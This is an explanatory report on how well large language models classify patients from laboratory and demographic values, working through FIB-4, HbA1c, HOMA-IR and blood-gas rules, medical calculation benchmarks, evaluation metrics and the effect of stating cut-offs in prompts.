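# Large language models as classifiers of patients from laboratory and demographic values: accuracy, prompt effects and evaluation

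## What does it mean to classify a patient from a few numbers?

Much of medical diagnosis starts from a few numbers, such as a patient's age, platelet count, liver enzyme levels and blood sugar. Classifying a patient from these numbers means assigning them to a category, usually "has the condition" or "does not", or estimating how likely they are to belong to it. Doctors do this with published cut-offs (values that separate two clinical categories) and small formulas. Statisticians use models fitted to past patients whose outcomes they know. Since about 2022, researchers have also tried giving the numbers to a large language model, a neural network that is trained on text and answers written requests, and asking it for the classification. This report covers general-purpose language models, like OpenAI's GPT-4, that have not been trained on the patients in question.

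### From a table row to an answer

Hospital records store these figures as structured variables, which are named fields that each hold a number or category. A language model takes text as input, so each patient's row must first be written out as text. The usual method is a template that puts each column name next to its value. *Transfer Learning of Tabular Data by Finetuning Large Language Models* (January 2025) gives the example "Age is 25. Sex is male." *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification* (2026) uses nearly the same format, with a colon instead of "is".

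More elaborate ways of writing out a row don't seem to help. *TabLLM* (Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues, 2022) compared nine formats for T0, an 11-billion-parameter model, including some in which a second language model turned the fields into natural prose. Those did worse than the templates, probably because the second model sometimes dropped fields or made things up (GPT-3 added "this car is a good choice" to a row about a car). When T0 had seen few or no solved examples, removing the column names or attaching them to the wrong values lowered its performance, and scrambling the values themselves lowered it further. So T0 was making some use of the actual numbers.

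Next comes the instruction. Row and instruction together make up the prompt, which is all the text the model receives. Njei, Njei and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Predict Advanced Liver Fibrosis*, told GPT-4 to act as a decision support tool in liver medicine and to estimate, as a percentage, the probability that a patient had advanced fibrosis, or heavy scarring of the liver. They also asked for a brief reason. Their sample patient is an invented one:

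- age 63
- platelet count 135 (thousand per microlitre)
- AST 35 and ALT 32 (two liver enzymes, in units per litre)
- HbA1c 6.8% (a measure of average blood sugar over the past two to three months)
- kidney filtration rate 58
- body-mass index 28

GPT-4 returned "Risk percentage = 55.9%" and a sentence that cited age, kidney function and glucose control. A short program then extracted the number from the reply and stored it as 0.559.

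Hegselmann and colleagues obtained a number without asking the model for a percentage. They asked a yes-or-no question, took the probabilities the model assigned to the words "Yes" and "No", and rescaled the two to add up to one. That figure comes from the model's internals, while GPT-4's 55.9% is text that it wrote. Neither is a risk in the medical sense unless it is calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 20% of the patients who get 20% turn out to have the condition.

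Three terms for prompts are common in this literature. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction and the patient's values, with no solved examples. A few-shot prompt adds a few patients with their correct answers. Hegselmann and colleagues instead use "few-shot" for fine-tuning, which adjusts the model itself on the labelled examples. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The fibrosis prompt above is zero-shot, but it isn't chain-of-thought, because the model gives its reason after the percentage, too late to help produce it.

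Researchers use general language models for this task mostly because trained models need data from patients with known outcomes, and there often aren't enough of these patients. Hegselmann and colleagues point to the roughly 10,000 rare diseases, each with very few patients, and hoped that a language model could use what it had learned from medical articles. Njei and colleagues add that a language model gives reasons in plain language, which a clinician can check. The practice came from machine learning. Earlier in 2022, Dinh and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-3 on table rows written as text, in a method called LIFT, and *TabLLM* followed that October with medical tables among its tests. The early medical results were modest. On a public diabetes data set of 768 people, zero-shot T0 scored 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a trained model that had all the training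 data scored 0.84. However, T0's training tasks had included nothing medical, and it is now a very old model.

### Rule tasks and prediction tasks

The American Diabetes Association's professional practice committee sets the HbA1c threshold for diabetes at 6.5% in *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* (2025), so the sample patient's 6.8% is in the diabetic range. Deciding this is a rule task, meaning that the answer follows from the given numbers by a known rule.

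Unless a patient has unequivocal signs of high blood sugar, the committee requires two abnormal results to diagnose diabetes, either from different tests or from the same test at two different times. An HbA1c of 7.0% followed by one of 6.8% is enough, but a single 6.8% is not. The questions "Is this value in the diabetic range?" and "Do these results establish diabetes?" can therefore have different correct answers for the same row of data. Both are still rule tasks, but a researcher who grades answers to the second question with the rule for the first will mark some correct answers wrong.

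A different question about the same patient is whether the liver is stiff. Elastography, a scan that measures liver stiffness in kilopascals (kPa) as a proxy for scarring, would answer it, and clinicians commonly use 8 kPa as the threshold. No rule determines the scan result from the blood results. Shaheen, Baguley and colleagues (2026), in *Diabetes and obesity reduce FIB-4 accuracy in MASLD referral pathways*, studied two Canadian groups of patients who had both blood tests and elastography. Among those whose blood results put them in the highest risk band, 157 of 414 in Calgary (38%) and 19 of 31 in Edmonton (61%) had a stiffness of 8 kPa or more. In the lowest band, 5.5% in Calgary and 8.1% in Edmonton did.

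That makes it a prediction task, where the numbers only make the condition more or less likely. Two patients can have identical rows when only one has the liver condition, so no method that uses only the row can classify both correctly. A score of 99% would be unremarkable on a rule task, but here it would be a reason to look for a mistake in the study. Doing well on the HbA1c question shows that a model can recall a threshold and compare a value with it, which is very little evidence about how it weighs platelets against age.

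### FIB-4, worked for one patient

The blood score behind those risk bands is called FIB-4, and doctors use it widely to decide who needs a liver scan. The formula, as given in *Simple Clinical Prediction Rules for Identifying Significant Liver Fibrosis*, is:

$$\text{FIB-4} = \frac{\text{age} \times \text{AST}}{\text{platelets} \times \sqrt{\text{ALT}}}$$

Age is in years, the enzymes are in units per litre, and platelets are in billions per litre, which is numerically the same as thousands per microlitre. For the sample patient, the numerator is 63 × 35 = 2,205 and the denominator is 135 × √32, or about 764. Dividing gives 2.89.

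Current guidelines for fatty liver disease sort the score into three bands. According to *Comparing FIB-4, VCTE, pSWE, 2D-SWE, and MRE Thresholds and Diagnostic Accuracies*, a meta-analysis of more than 50,000 patients, a score below 1.3 is low risk, a score above 2.67 is high risk, and anything between is indeterminate. The American Diabetes Association (2025) recommends repeating the test in a year for low-risk patients, referring high-risk patients to a specialist, and doing a further non-invasive test for those in between. The sample patient, with a score of 2.89, would be referred to a specialist.

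FIB-4 rises with age regardless of the liver's condition, so the lower cut-off increases to 2.0 from age 65, as in *Bidirectional relationship between metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease and type 2 diabetes*. A patient with a score of 1.6 would therefore be sent for a scan at 64 but reassured at 65. Older cut-offs also still appear in print. The original 2006 study, in patients with both HIV and hepatitis C, proposed 1.45 and 3.25, which would put the sample patient in the middle band. A language model's training text presumably includes both pairs of cut-offs.

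The low platelet count accounts for nearly half of this patient's score. With the average count in the fibrosis study, about 257, the same person would score 1.52. GPT-4's stated reason for its 55.9% didn't mention platelets at all. (Njei and colleagues also print this row a second time with the age as 72 and the same 55.9%. At 72 the FIB-4 would be 3.30, so the band doesn't change.)

The same four numbers can be used for a rule task, calculating FIB-4 and naming the band, or a prediction task, guessing what the scan will show.

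### Three things that people call a threshold

Papers in this area use "threshold" for three different things, and it is easy to lose track of which one has moved.

One kind of cut-off, such as 6.5% for HbA1c or 1.3 for FIB-4, applies to an input value. If a researcher writes it into the prompt, it is a stated cut-off.

Another is the cut-off that defines the outcome, here 8 kPa. It is part of the reference standard, the test or judgement that researchers take as the truth when they score the answers. Moving it changes who counts as ill without changing the model's answers. The cut-off is also an imperfect guide to who is ill. The diabetes association's consensus report, as the American College of Physicians (2025) summarised it, uses a cut-off of 8.0 kPa to rule *out* advanced fibrosis, so a reading above it doesn't prove that a patient has the condition. Tajudin, Hagström and Rössner (2024),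 in *Successful Example of Implementing Screening of Liver Fibrosis in Specialist Diabetes Care*, followed up patients at or above 8 kPa in a Stockholm hospital. Six had cirrhosis, the most severe stage, but of nine others with a biopsy result, only one had advanced fibrosis.

The decision threshold is the percentage in the model's output above which a patient counts as positive. Njei and colleagues used 40.5% for GPT-4 and 45% for GPT-3.5, so the sample patient, with a reply of 55.9%, counted as positive. With a threshold of 60%, the same reply would have been negative. They chose the thresholds that maximized Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. This method treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, but a clinic might well consider one worse than the other.

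When FIB-4 is itself the test under study, with no language model involved, its 1.3 does the job of a decision threshold.

### Scoring the answers

We can define the usual measures using a real table from the Stockholm clinic. All of its patients had type 2 diabetes, and most were complicated cases. Tajudin and colleagues counted FIB-4 as elevated at 1.3 or above in patients under 65 and above 2.0 in older patients, then compared this classification with the scan result.

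| | Elevated FIB-4 | Normal FIB-4 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stiffness 8 kPa or more | 14 (true positives) | 27 (false negatives) | 41 |
| Stiffness below 8 kPa | 9 (false positives) | 86 (true negatives) | 95 |
| Total | 23 | 113 | 136 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the test flags (14 of 41, or 34%). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the test does not flag (86 of 95, or 91%). Both are calculated from the rows of the table, which group patients by whether they have the condition. A doctor interpreting a test result needs the columns, which group patients by result. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition (14 of 23, or 61%), and the negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who don't (86 of 113, or 76%).

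Accuracy is a poor guide here. FIB-4 classified 100 of the 136 patients correctly (74%), but calling every patient healthy would have been correct for 95 (70%) while missing all 41 patients with stiff livers. Because there were only 41, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is also wide, from 20% to 50%.

Tajudin and colleagues also scored the same FIB-4 results against a stricter outcome of 12 kPa. The test flagged the same 23 patients, but only 7 of them now counted as ill. The positive predictive value fell from 61% to 30% and the negative predictive value rose from 76% to 89%, only because the definition of the condition had changed.

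Predictive values also depend on how common the condition is, as the European liver, diabetes and obesity associations point out in their *EASL–EASD–EASO Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2024). In Stockholm, 30% of the patients in the table had stiff livers, compared with 9% in Calgary, where patients came from primary care. If the test kept its Stockholm sensitivity and specificity in Calgary, it would correctly flag about 32 of every 1,000 patients and wrongly flag about 86, giving a positive predictive value of 27%.

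Sensitivity and specificity trade off against each other as the cut-off on the score moves. In 541 patients with fatty liver disease, described in *Noninvasive Tests (NITs) for Hepatic Fibrosis in Fatty Liver Syndrome*, a FIB-4 cut-off of 1.3 had a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 71% for advanced fibrosis. At 2.67 the same score in the same people had 33% and 98%. (The Stockholm sensitivity of 34% is far below 74% even though the cut-off was similar. The outcome was different, and so were the patients: Shaheen and colleagues found that diabetes and obesity make a stiff liver more likely at any given FIB-4.)

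Researchers can compare scores without fixing a cut-off by using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it, counting ties as half. The Stockholm table contains 41 × 95 = 3,895 pairs of one patient with the condition and one without. When FIB-4 is reduced to "elevated" or "normal", it orders 1,204 pairs correctly and 243 incorrectly, and ties on 2,448, for an AUROC of 0.62. The full score breaks most of those ties. Its AUROC was 0.80 in the 541 patients, and for stiffness of at least 8 kPa it was 0.71 in Calgary and 0.74 in Edmonton.

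AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a language model halved every percentage it gave, turning the sample patient's 55.9% into 28%, its AUROC would not change.

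## Can a language model apply a numeric medical rule correctly?

A numeric rule gives one right answer for each patient, so a perfect score is possible and plain accuracy is a reasonable measure. Models from 2026 get most of these answers right if they have the rule in the prompt or can run code. Models that recall the rule from memory often do much worse, mainly because they use the wrong formula or the wrong version of the right one.

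### Five steps, and how their errors compound

Naming the sample patient's FIB-4 band takes five steps:

1. Read the four values and their units. The platelet count of 135 is in thousands per microlitre, but another laboratory might print it as 135,000.
2. Recall the formula and the current cut-offs, not the ones from 2006.
3. Compute the score, which is 2,205 divided by about 764.
4. Compare 2.89 with 2.67.
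5. Combine the result with any other criteria, such as age for FIB-4 or a second abnormal result for diabetes.

If a model does each of a rule's five steps correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right 95% of the time (0.99⁵). At 95% accuracy per step, this falls to 77%.

In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a small fine-tuned model, Qwen3-8B, to extract the values for 55 medical calculators from patient notes. It got 97.5% of the individual values right. A calculation needs about six values on average, so if errors were independent, 14% of patients would have at least one wrong value. Extraction errors spoiled only 7% of the answers (80 of 1,100). Part of the difference is probably that several mistakes tend to occur in the same difficult note. In other cases,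 a wrong value doesn't change the answer. For example, the sample patient's FIB-4 would have to come out 8% too low before the band changed, though a much smaller error would change the band for a patient with a score of 1.31.

### How models represent numbers

A language model receives a number such as 135 as one or more tokens, which are short strings from a fixed list, rather than as a quantity. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into these tokens, and the model writes its answer one token at a time. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models use a separate token for each digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open-source GPT models have a single token for every number of up to three digits.

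Longer numbers need more than one token. *IGC* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left. A platelet count of 135000 becomes "135" and "000", but 95000 becomes "950" and "00", so the lower count starts with the larger token. The meaning of "950" depends on how many digits follow it. Adding commas fixes the grouping, and *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) cites gains of up to 20% in integer arithmetic from doing so. Decimals can cause similar errors. If a tokenizer splits 6.45 and 6.5 at the decimal point, the last pieces are "45" and "5", and a model that treated those as whole numbers would put an HbA1c of 6.45% above the 6.5% cut-off.

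The tokens a model writes may matter as much as the ones it reads. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small models from scratch on three-digit sums such as 347 + 231 and changed only the tokens. Models that read and wrote single digits reached 100% accuracy. Models that read and wrote whole numbers often failed to train properly, and even the best averaged 85%. Baeumel and colleagues argue that a model that writes 578 as one token has to compute the whole sum in a single pass through the network, whereas a model that writes digits can compute one column at a time. The training curves support this explanation, but the final accuracies support it less clearly, because the best models that used single digits for only the input or only the output all reached about 99%.

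It's hard to say how much this matters in medicine, because those models had four layers and learned only addition. Most laboratory values have three digits or fewer, so I expect more trouble with decimals and intermediate results like 2,205 than with the inputs. But a gap between two models on a calculation test may partly reflect their tokenizers, and readers usually can't check. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that only about 10% reported how their models split numbers.

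### What the calculation benchmarks measure

The most widely used test is MedCalc-Bench, from 2024. *Medmarks* (2026) describes it as having 20 questions for each of 55 calculators. For each question, the model reads a patient note and calculates one result. Some calculators add up points for the criteria a patient meets, and those answers must match exactly. Others apply an equation, and an answer within 5% counts as correct. Because the input is a prose note, the model also has to find values that a table row would list directly.

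The table below shows results on MedCalc-Bench Verified, a corrected version of MedCalc-Bench. Zhong and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B. Krohn-Grimberghe ran the two GLM models, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026). The Claude results are from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Model | Help it had | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
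| Qwen3-8B | None | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Instruction to reason step by step | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | One solved example | 62.7% |
| GLM-4.6V | No formula | 51.9% |
| GLM-4.6V | Formula in the prompt | 81.5% |
| GLM-4.7 (275 questions) | No formula | 36.0% |
| GLM-4.7 (275 questions) | Formula in the prompt | 85.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Python | 85.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Python | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to extract values | Calculator programs written by GPT-5.5 | 86.7% |

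Step-by-step reasoning more than doubled Qwen3-8B's score. A model that writes down "63 × 35 = 2,205" can use the product in its next step instead of doing the whole calculation at once. One solved example doubled the score again, probably because it also shows the formula.

The formula made the largest difference for the GLM models, adding 30 percentage points for GLM-4.6V and almost 50 for GLM-4.7. GLM-4.6V could run Python and may have done so without being asked, which would explain its higher starting point. Once the formula was provided, detailed instructions to work in steps changed little. GLM-4.6V gained half a percentage point and GLM-4.7 lost one and a half.

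Krohn-Grimberghe estimates that errors in recalling formulas lower accuracy by about 30 points, errors in arithmetic by 5 to 13 and errors in extraction by 3 to 5. The first estimate is the most reliable. The arithmetic estimate comes from comparing the GLM models with GPT-5.2, a stronger model that is presumably also better at reading notes, so the estimate may include some extraction errors. With search and other tools, GPT-5.2 solved 140 of the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V had failed when given the formula and step-by-step guidance. Krohn-Grimberghe attributed 29 of the remaining 58 failures to the model and 19 to faults in the benchmark, and could not decide on 10. If GPT-5.2 would also have solved every question that GLM-4.6V did, its accuracy would be between 95% and 97%.

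A model that runs code avoids arithmetic errors but can still recall a rule incorrectly. When GPT-5.5 wrote programs for the 55 calculators without looking up the rules, the programs gave the right answer only 74% of the time, even with correct patient values. Zhong and colleagues then let it retrieve the published rules and correct its programs against eight solved cases per calculator, which raised the figure to 95%. They didn't test retrieval and correction separately. Some of the gain is specific to the benchmark, since the solved cases show its conventions on rounding and dates.

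With those programs in place, 146 answers were still wrong, 80 because of extraction and 66 because of the programs. One extraction error involved the HEART score, which estimates risk in patients with chest pain. The note listed atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, but did not say that the patient had high cholesterol. The extraction model recorded that risk factor as absent, an error that a calculator cannot correct, so the score came out as 4 instead of 5.

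Low scores on the original benchmark were partly due to errors in its answer key. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, had five runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute each answer with web search and code. They concluded that at least 27% of the original answers were wrong or impossible to compute from the note. The benchmark's creators had used GPT-4 to read the notes, and in one case GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin. Physicians then worked out 50 of the disputed answers. Their answers matched the original key in 10 cases and the new one in 37.

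Four leading models from February 2026, all with search and code, scored 63% to 69% against the original answer key. The same responses scored 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new key. The new scores are probably slightly too high, because Ye and colleagues left out 160 questions on which the Gemini runs disagreed, and those are likely to be harder.

The human-written calculators had errors too. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20, including incorrect platelet scaling in FIB-4 and a misspelt variable name that removed the liver-disease points from every patient's comorbidity score.

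Newer benchmarks are broader or closer to clinical practice. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) covers more than 700 calculation tasks. *MedCalc-Pro* (2026) has 2,268 cases. Some require several calculators or use one calculator's result as input to another, and some don't name the calculator. In *MedMCP-Calc* (2026), the model gets a vague request and has to search a database of patient records. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 34% of those calculations correctly, compared with 61% on MedCalc-Bench with Python. Models invented medical facts, miscalculated, and sometimes didn't use the tools they had. Finding the right data and choosing the right rule are evidently hard, but a model doesn't have to do either when it is given a named rule and a complete table row.

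### Liver scores from real patient reports

Masthoff, Zipser and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of GPT-based large language models in hepatocellular carcinoma stratification*, tested four OpenAI models on the German-language reports of 106 patients with liver cancer. They asked for three scores of liver function. Child–Pugh adds up points for five findings, two of which (fluid in the abdomen and confusion caused by liver failure) aren't blood values. The other two scores, ALBI and MELD, are equations:

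$$\text{ALBI} = 0.66 \times \log_{10}(\text{bilirubin}) - 0.085 \times \text{albumin}$$

$$\text{MELD} = 10 \times (0.957 \ln(\text{creatinine}) + 0.378 \ln(\text{bilirubin}) + 1.12 \ln(\text{INR}) + 0.643)$$

INR is a measure of blood clotting. ALBI uses bilirubin in micromoles per litre and MELD uses it in milligrams per decilitre, so it is easy to enter the value in the wrong unit. A patient with a bilirubin of 20.5 micromoles per litre and an albumin of 35 grams per litre has an ALBI score of −2.11, which is grade 2. Entering the same bilirubin as 1.2, its value in milligrams per decilitre, gives −2.92, which is grade 1.

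Masthoff and colleagues used two prompts. The short one only named the scores. The long one gave the ALBI formula and grade cut-offs, and the MELD formula with the rule that values below 1 count as 1. These are the error rates:

| Score and prompt | GPT-4 | o1 | o3 | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child–Pugh, short | 13.2% | 5.7% | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| Child–Pugh, long | 14.2% | 6.6% | 2.8% | 4.7% |
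| ALBI, short | 59.4% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| ALBI, long | 12.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 14.2% |
| MELD, short | 88.7% | 45.3% | 23.6% | 3.8% |
| MELD, long | 21.7% | 3.8% | 5.7% | 14.2% |

(The GPT-5.4 runs are from April 2026. The paper dates the others to December 2024, which is hard to square with o3's public release in April 2025.)

Prompt length made no significant difference for Child–Pugh, which is unsurprising because the long prompt contained no Child–Pugh rule and only asked for "appropriate scoring systems". Where the long prompt supplied a formula, GPT-4 made far fewer errors, and o1 and o3 also improved significantly on MELD. So the long prompt helped by supplying the rule.

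With the short prompt, GPT-4 made 63 ALBI errors, 93% of which came from a wrong source or formula. With the long prompt, it made 13, about 8 of which were arithmetic errors. The newer models made few Child–Pugh errors, and most of those came from misreading the report.

GPT-5.4, by contrast, did worse with the long prompt, making 15 errors on each equation compared with 4 with the short prompt. For ALBI the difference was not statistically significant, and most of the long-prompt errors were arithmetic. A formula in the prompt may have led GPT-5.4 to work out the logarithms in text instead of using code, but nothing in the study confirms this. The sample is too small to rank the newer models on Child–Pugh. GPT-5.4 made errors on 5 of 106 patients (4.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 11%), and o3 made only two fewer.

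### Blood gases: calculating versus interpreting

*Human-in-the-Loop Performance of LLM-Assisted Arterial Blood Gas Interpretation* (Ayala-De la Cruz, Arenas-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) supplied the numbers directly, whereas the models in the liver study had to find them in long reports. A blood-gas test shows whether the blood is too acidic or too alkaline, and whether breathing or metabolism is responsible. Three medical students each put the same 200 cases to one chatbot, either ChatGPT with GPT-4o, Copilot with GPT-4, or Gemini (1.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash). Two pathologists provided the reference standard.

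The hard part is detecting a second disorder behind the main one. When metabolism makes the blood too acidic, the patient breathes faster to remove carbon dioxide, and a formula gives the level to expect:

$$\text{expected CO}_2 = 1.5 \times \text{bicarbonate} + 8 \pm 2$$

For a bicarbonate of 14, the expected carbon dioxide pressure is 29, and a normal response is anywhere from 27 to 31. A patient with a measured pressure of 34 therefore also has a breathing problem.

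The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The chatbots scored between 0.88 and 0.95 for the main disorder, but between 0.61 and 0.65 for the main and secondary disorders together.

In a second round, which the study calls "supervision", the chatbots still did the calculations, but the students compared each calculated value with the measured one and decided what it meant. Agreement on both disorders rose to 0.91 for ChatGPT and 0.81 for the other two. The students didn't check the inputs, which came from a spreadsheet in both rounds. This suggests that the chatbots' main weakness was in the last two steps, comparing and combining, more than in the arithmetic. The evidence is limited, however, because the students also repaired some arithmetic errors by writing a corrective prompt when a calculated response went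 in the wrong direction, and because the second round took place months after the first, possibly with improved models.

Published versions of the rule also differ. The prompts did not state the tolerance of ±2, and some authors prefer ±5 for every disorder except the metabolic acidosis in the example above. When Ayala-De la Cruz and colleagues switched to the wider tolerance, 33 of their 74 mixed cases became simple ones, and the new reference standard agreed with the old one at a kappa of only 0.81. Supervised Copilot and Gemini agreed with the pathologists about as closely as the two versions of the rule agreed with each other. The wider tolerance did not improve the unsupervised results. ChatGPT's agreement fell from 0.65 to 0.51, and the other two models' agreement stayed about the same.

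Perhaps more worrying, when a patient in the pilot tests had low albumin, the chatbots tended to attribute it to chronic liver disease and then suggest a breathing disorder that often accompanies that disease, even when the other numbers didn't support one. They were predicting from associations instead of applying the rule. Ayala-De la Cruz and colleagues excluded patients with low albumin from the main study, so its results don't cover these cases.

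### When ordinary software is the better tool

If the values are already in table fields and the rule is fixed, there is little reason to use a language model for the calculation. The FIB-4 rule fits in a few lines of Python:

```
def fib4_band(age, ast, alt, platelets):
    score = age * ast / (platelets * alt ** 0.5)
    lower = 2.0 if age >= 65 else 1.3
    if score < lower:
        return "low"
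    if score > 2.67:
        return "high"
    return "indeterminate"
```

This function returns "high" for the sample patient every time, costs almost nothing to run, and lets anyone read its cut-offs in the code. However, it applies the formula to any values it is given. If a laboratory reports platelets as 135,000 instead of 135, the score becomes 0.003 and the function returns "low". A sensible version would reject platelet counts outside a plausible range.

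A language model is more useful when some of the inputs are in prose. Medical staff in the liver study needed about nine and a half minutes per patient to check and gather the data and calculate the scores. A model can take over collecting values from letters and scan reports, then pass them to a conventional program, as in Zhong and colleagues' system. GPT-5.5 wrote all 55 programs in 147 calls, and after that processing each patient took under three seconds on two graphics cards.

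A bug in such a program affects every patient whose data trigger it. One of GPT-5.5's programs, which converted doses between steroids, searched each drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Because "hydrocortisone" contains "cortisone", the program treated hydrocortisone as cortisone and returned 4.89 mg of dexamethasone instead of the benchmark's 6.03 mg. Checking the program on eight randomly chosen cases had not exposed the bug. A better set of checks would include every drug name the program accepts and, for a classification rule, values just below, at and just above each cut-off.

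## What changes when the prompt states a cut-off?

On the calculation benchmarks, putting the formula in the prompt raised two models' scores by at least 30 percentage points. Stating a cut-off can also raise a score, but there are several possible causes, and some of them don't make the model any better at telling who is ill.

### A score with no agreed cut-off

In insulin resistance, the body's tissues respond weakly to insulin, so the pancreas has to release more of it to keep blood sugar normal. The reference test is slow and expensive: clinicians infuse insulin and measure how much glucose they must add to keep blood sugar steady. A common substitute is a score called HOMA-IR, which needs only one fasting blood sample. Rodzeń, Rodzeń and colleagues (2026), in *Insulin Resistance*, give this formula for glucose in milligrams per decilitre and insulin in microunits per millilitre:

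$$\text{HOMA-IR} = \frac{\text{glucose} \times \text{insulin}}{405}$$

A patient with a glucose of 95 and an insulin of 9 scores 855 / 405, or 2.11. Rodzeń and colleagues report that researchers often use 2.5 as the adult cut-off, and by that standard the patient isn't insulin resistant. García, De Sanctis and Celli Kubler (2026), in *Before the storm*, put the usual adult range at 2.0 to 2.5. At 2.0, the same patient is insulin resistant. The two classifications differ only because the cut-offs differ, so rechecking the arithmetic or the blood results wouldn't settle which to use.

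These are some of the cut-offs that the two reviews list:

| Population | Cut-off | Patient with 2.11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men in China | 1.70 | Resistant |
| Czech adults, to detect prediabetes | 1.82 | Resistant |
| Qatar | 1.88 | Resistant |
| Thai women with polycystic ovary syndrome | 2.0 | Resistant |
| Brazil | 2.35 | Not resistant |
| Adults, in frequent use | 2.5 | Not resistant |
| Czech adults, to detect diabetes | 3.63 | Not resistant |

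Reported cut-offs span a wider range, from 1.37 to 3.63 in the review by García and colleagues and from 1.7 to 3.875 in the review by Rodzeń and colleagues. At a glucose of 95, any insulin level between about 5.8 and 16.5 gives a score between the lowest and highest of these cut-offs. Both reviews conclude that no universal cut-off exists.

The cut-offs vary partly because they serve different purposes. The Thai cut-off is used to screen for poor glucose tolerance, with a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 61%. The lower Czech cut-off performs worse overall, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 66%. Rodzeń and colleagues also point to differences in age, ethnicity, obesity and laboratory methods.

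Suppose a researcher asks a language model whether a patient is insulin resistant without stating a cut-off, then grades the answer using a cut-off of 2.5. If the patient's value is below 2.5, the answer "yes" is marked wrong. Adding "use a cut-off of 2.5" to the prompt would probably correct the answer, but the only information it adds is which cut-off the researcher had in mind.

### Four effects of a stated cut-off

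Stating a cut-off in the prompt may supply a number that the model cannot reliably produce itself. The simplest way to check is to ask the model for the cut-off several times, without giving it a patient to classify. If the missing number was the problem, stating it should help most where those answers are wrong or inconsistent, and should make almost no difference for the widely published 6.5% HbA1c threshold for diabetes.

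The stated cut-off may instead specify which of several competing definitions to use, as in the HOMA-IR example. In that case, the model's answers without a cut-off already follow a published definition, but not the one the researcher used. Rescoring the answers against that definition removes most of the "errors". The blood-gas study had the same problem because published versions of its rule differ.

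A stated cut-off can also turn a prediction task into a rule task. To predict whether a patient has a stiff liver, a model has to weigh age, platelets and enzymes. If the prompt adds "count a FIB-4 above 2.67 as positive", the model only has to calculate FIB-4 and apply the cut-off. It could then agree with the FIB-4 rule 100% of the time, but it would agree with the liver scan no more often than the rule does. As the Calgary figures showed, most patients in the highest FIB-4 band may not have a stiff liver. Evaluators can detect this effect by scoring the answers against a reference standard that doesn't depend on the cut-off, such as the scan. If agreement with the rule jumps while agreement with the scan stays the same, the cut-off has changed the task without improving the model's diagnostic ability.

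Finally, a model's answers may shift toward the stated cut-off whether or not it is right, much as an irrelevant figure can anchor a person's estimate. A researcher can test for this with a wrong cut-off. For example, a prompt could ask whether a patient with HbA1c results of 7.0% and 6.8% has diabetes, and mention in passing that the clinic flags values above 7.5%. The diagnosis is still diabetes, so a model that switches to "no" has followed a number it should have ignored. But if the prompt had said "classify using 7.5%", "no" would have been correct, so the researcher has to decide in advance whether the stated number is an instruction or just information.

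The most informative check is to change the stated cut-off while keeping the patient data the same. For example, if four patients have HOMA-IR scores of 1.5, 2.11, 2.4 and 3.2, moving the cut-off from 2.0 to 2.5 should change the classifications of the patients at 2.11 and 2.4 from resistant to not resistant and leave the other two unchanged. If no classifications change, the model isn't using the stated cut-off. If the classification of the patient at 3.2 changes, something other than the comparison is affecting the answer. Correct changes show that the model applies the cut-off it was given, but they aren't evidence that the cut-off is a good one.

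### When the model has to supply the normal range

How much a model gains from a stated range depends partly on what it would have used otherwise. Meyer, Schömig and Streichert (2025), in *ChatGPT and reference intervals*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o for reference intervals, the ranges that laboratories treat as normal. Each request described an imaginary 30-year-old, 170 cm tall and weighing 70 kg, and only the sex and the laboratory test varied. The researchers sent each request 100 times per session, in ten sessions per model, for a total of 726,000 requests.

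The coefficient of variation of the replies (their standard deviation divided by their mean) had a median of 26.5% for the lower limit of the range and 15.8% for the upper limit. For a test with an upper limit of about 40, a coefficient of 15.8% means a standard deviation of about 6, so a result of 43 would be normal by the limits in some replies and raised by those in others.

The newer models' answers varied less. GPT-3.5 Turbo's median variation at the upper limit was nearly four times GPT-4o's. The lower limit varied three times as much for tests that laboratories have not standardised, such as some tumour markers, as for well-standardised ones like blood pH. Some replies were strange. In one about cyclosporin, a transplant drug, the model gave the usual range of 50 to 200 nanograms per millilitre, then multiplied both ends by the patient's weight to get 3,500 to 14,000.

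Meyer and colleagues could analyse only 246,842 replies, covering 47 tests. They dropped tests for which the models kept changing the units, and they note that the models may be least reliable on those tests, so the real variation may be larger. The study measured repeatability, not correctness, so a model that gave the same wrong range every time would have scored perfectly. All three models are now old. Still, the pattern fits the missing-fact explanation, under which a stated range should help most for tests whose published ranges disagree.

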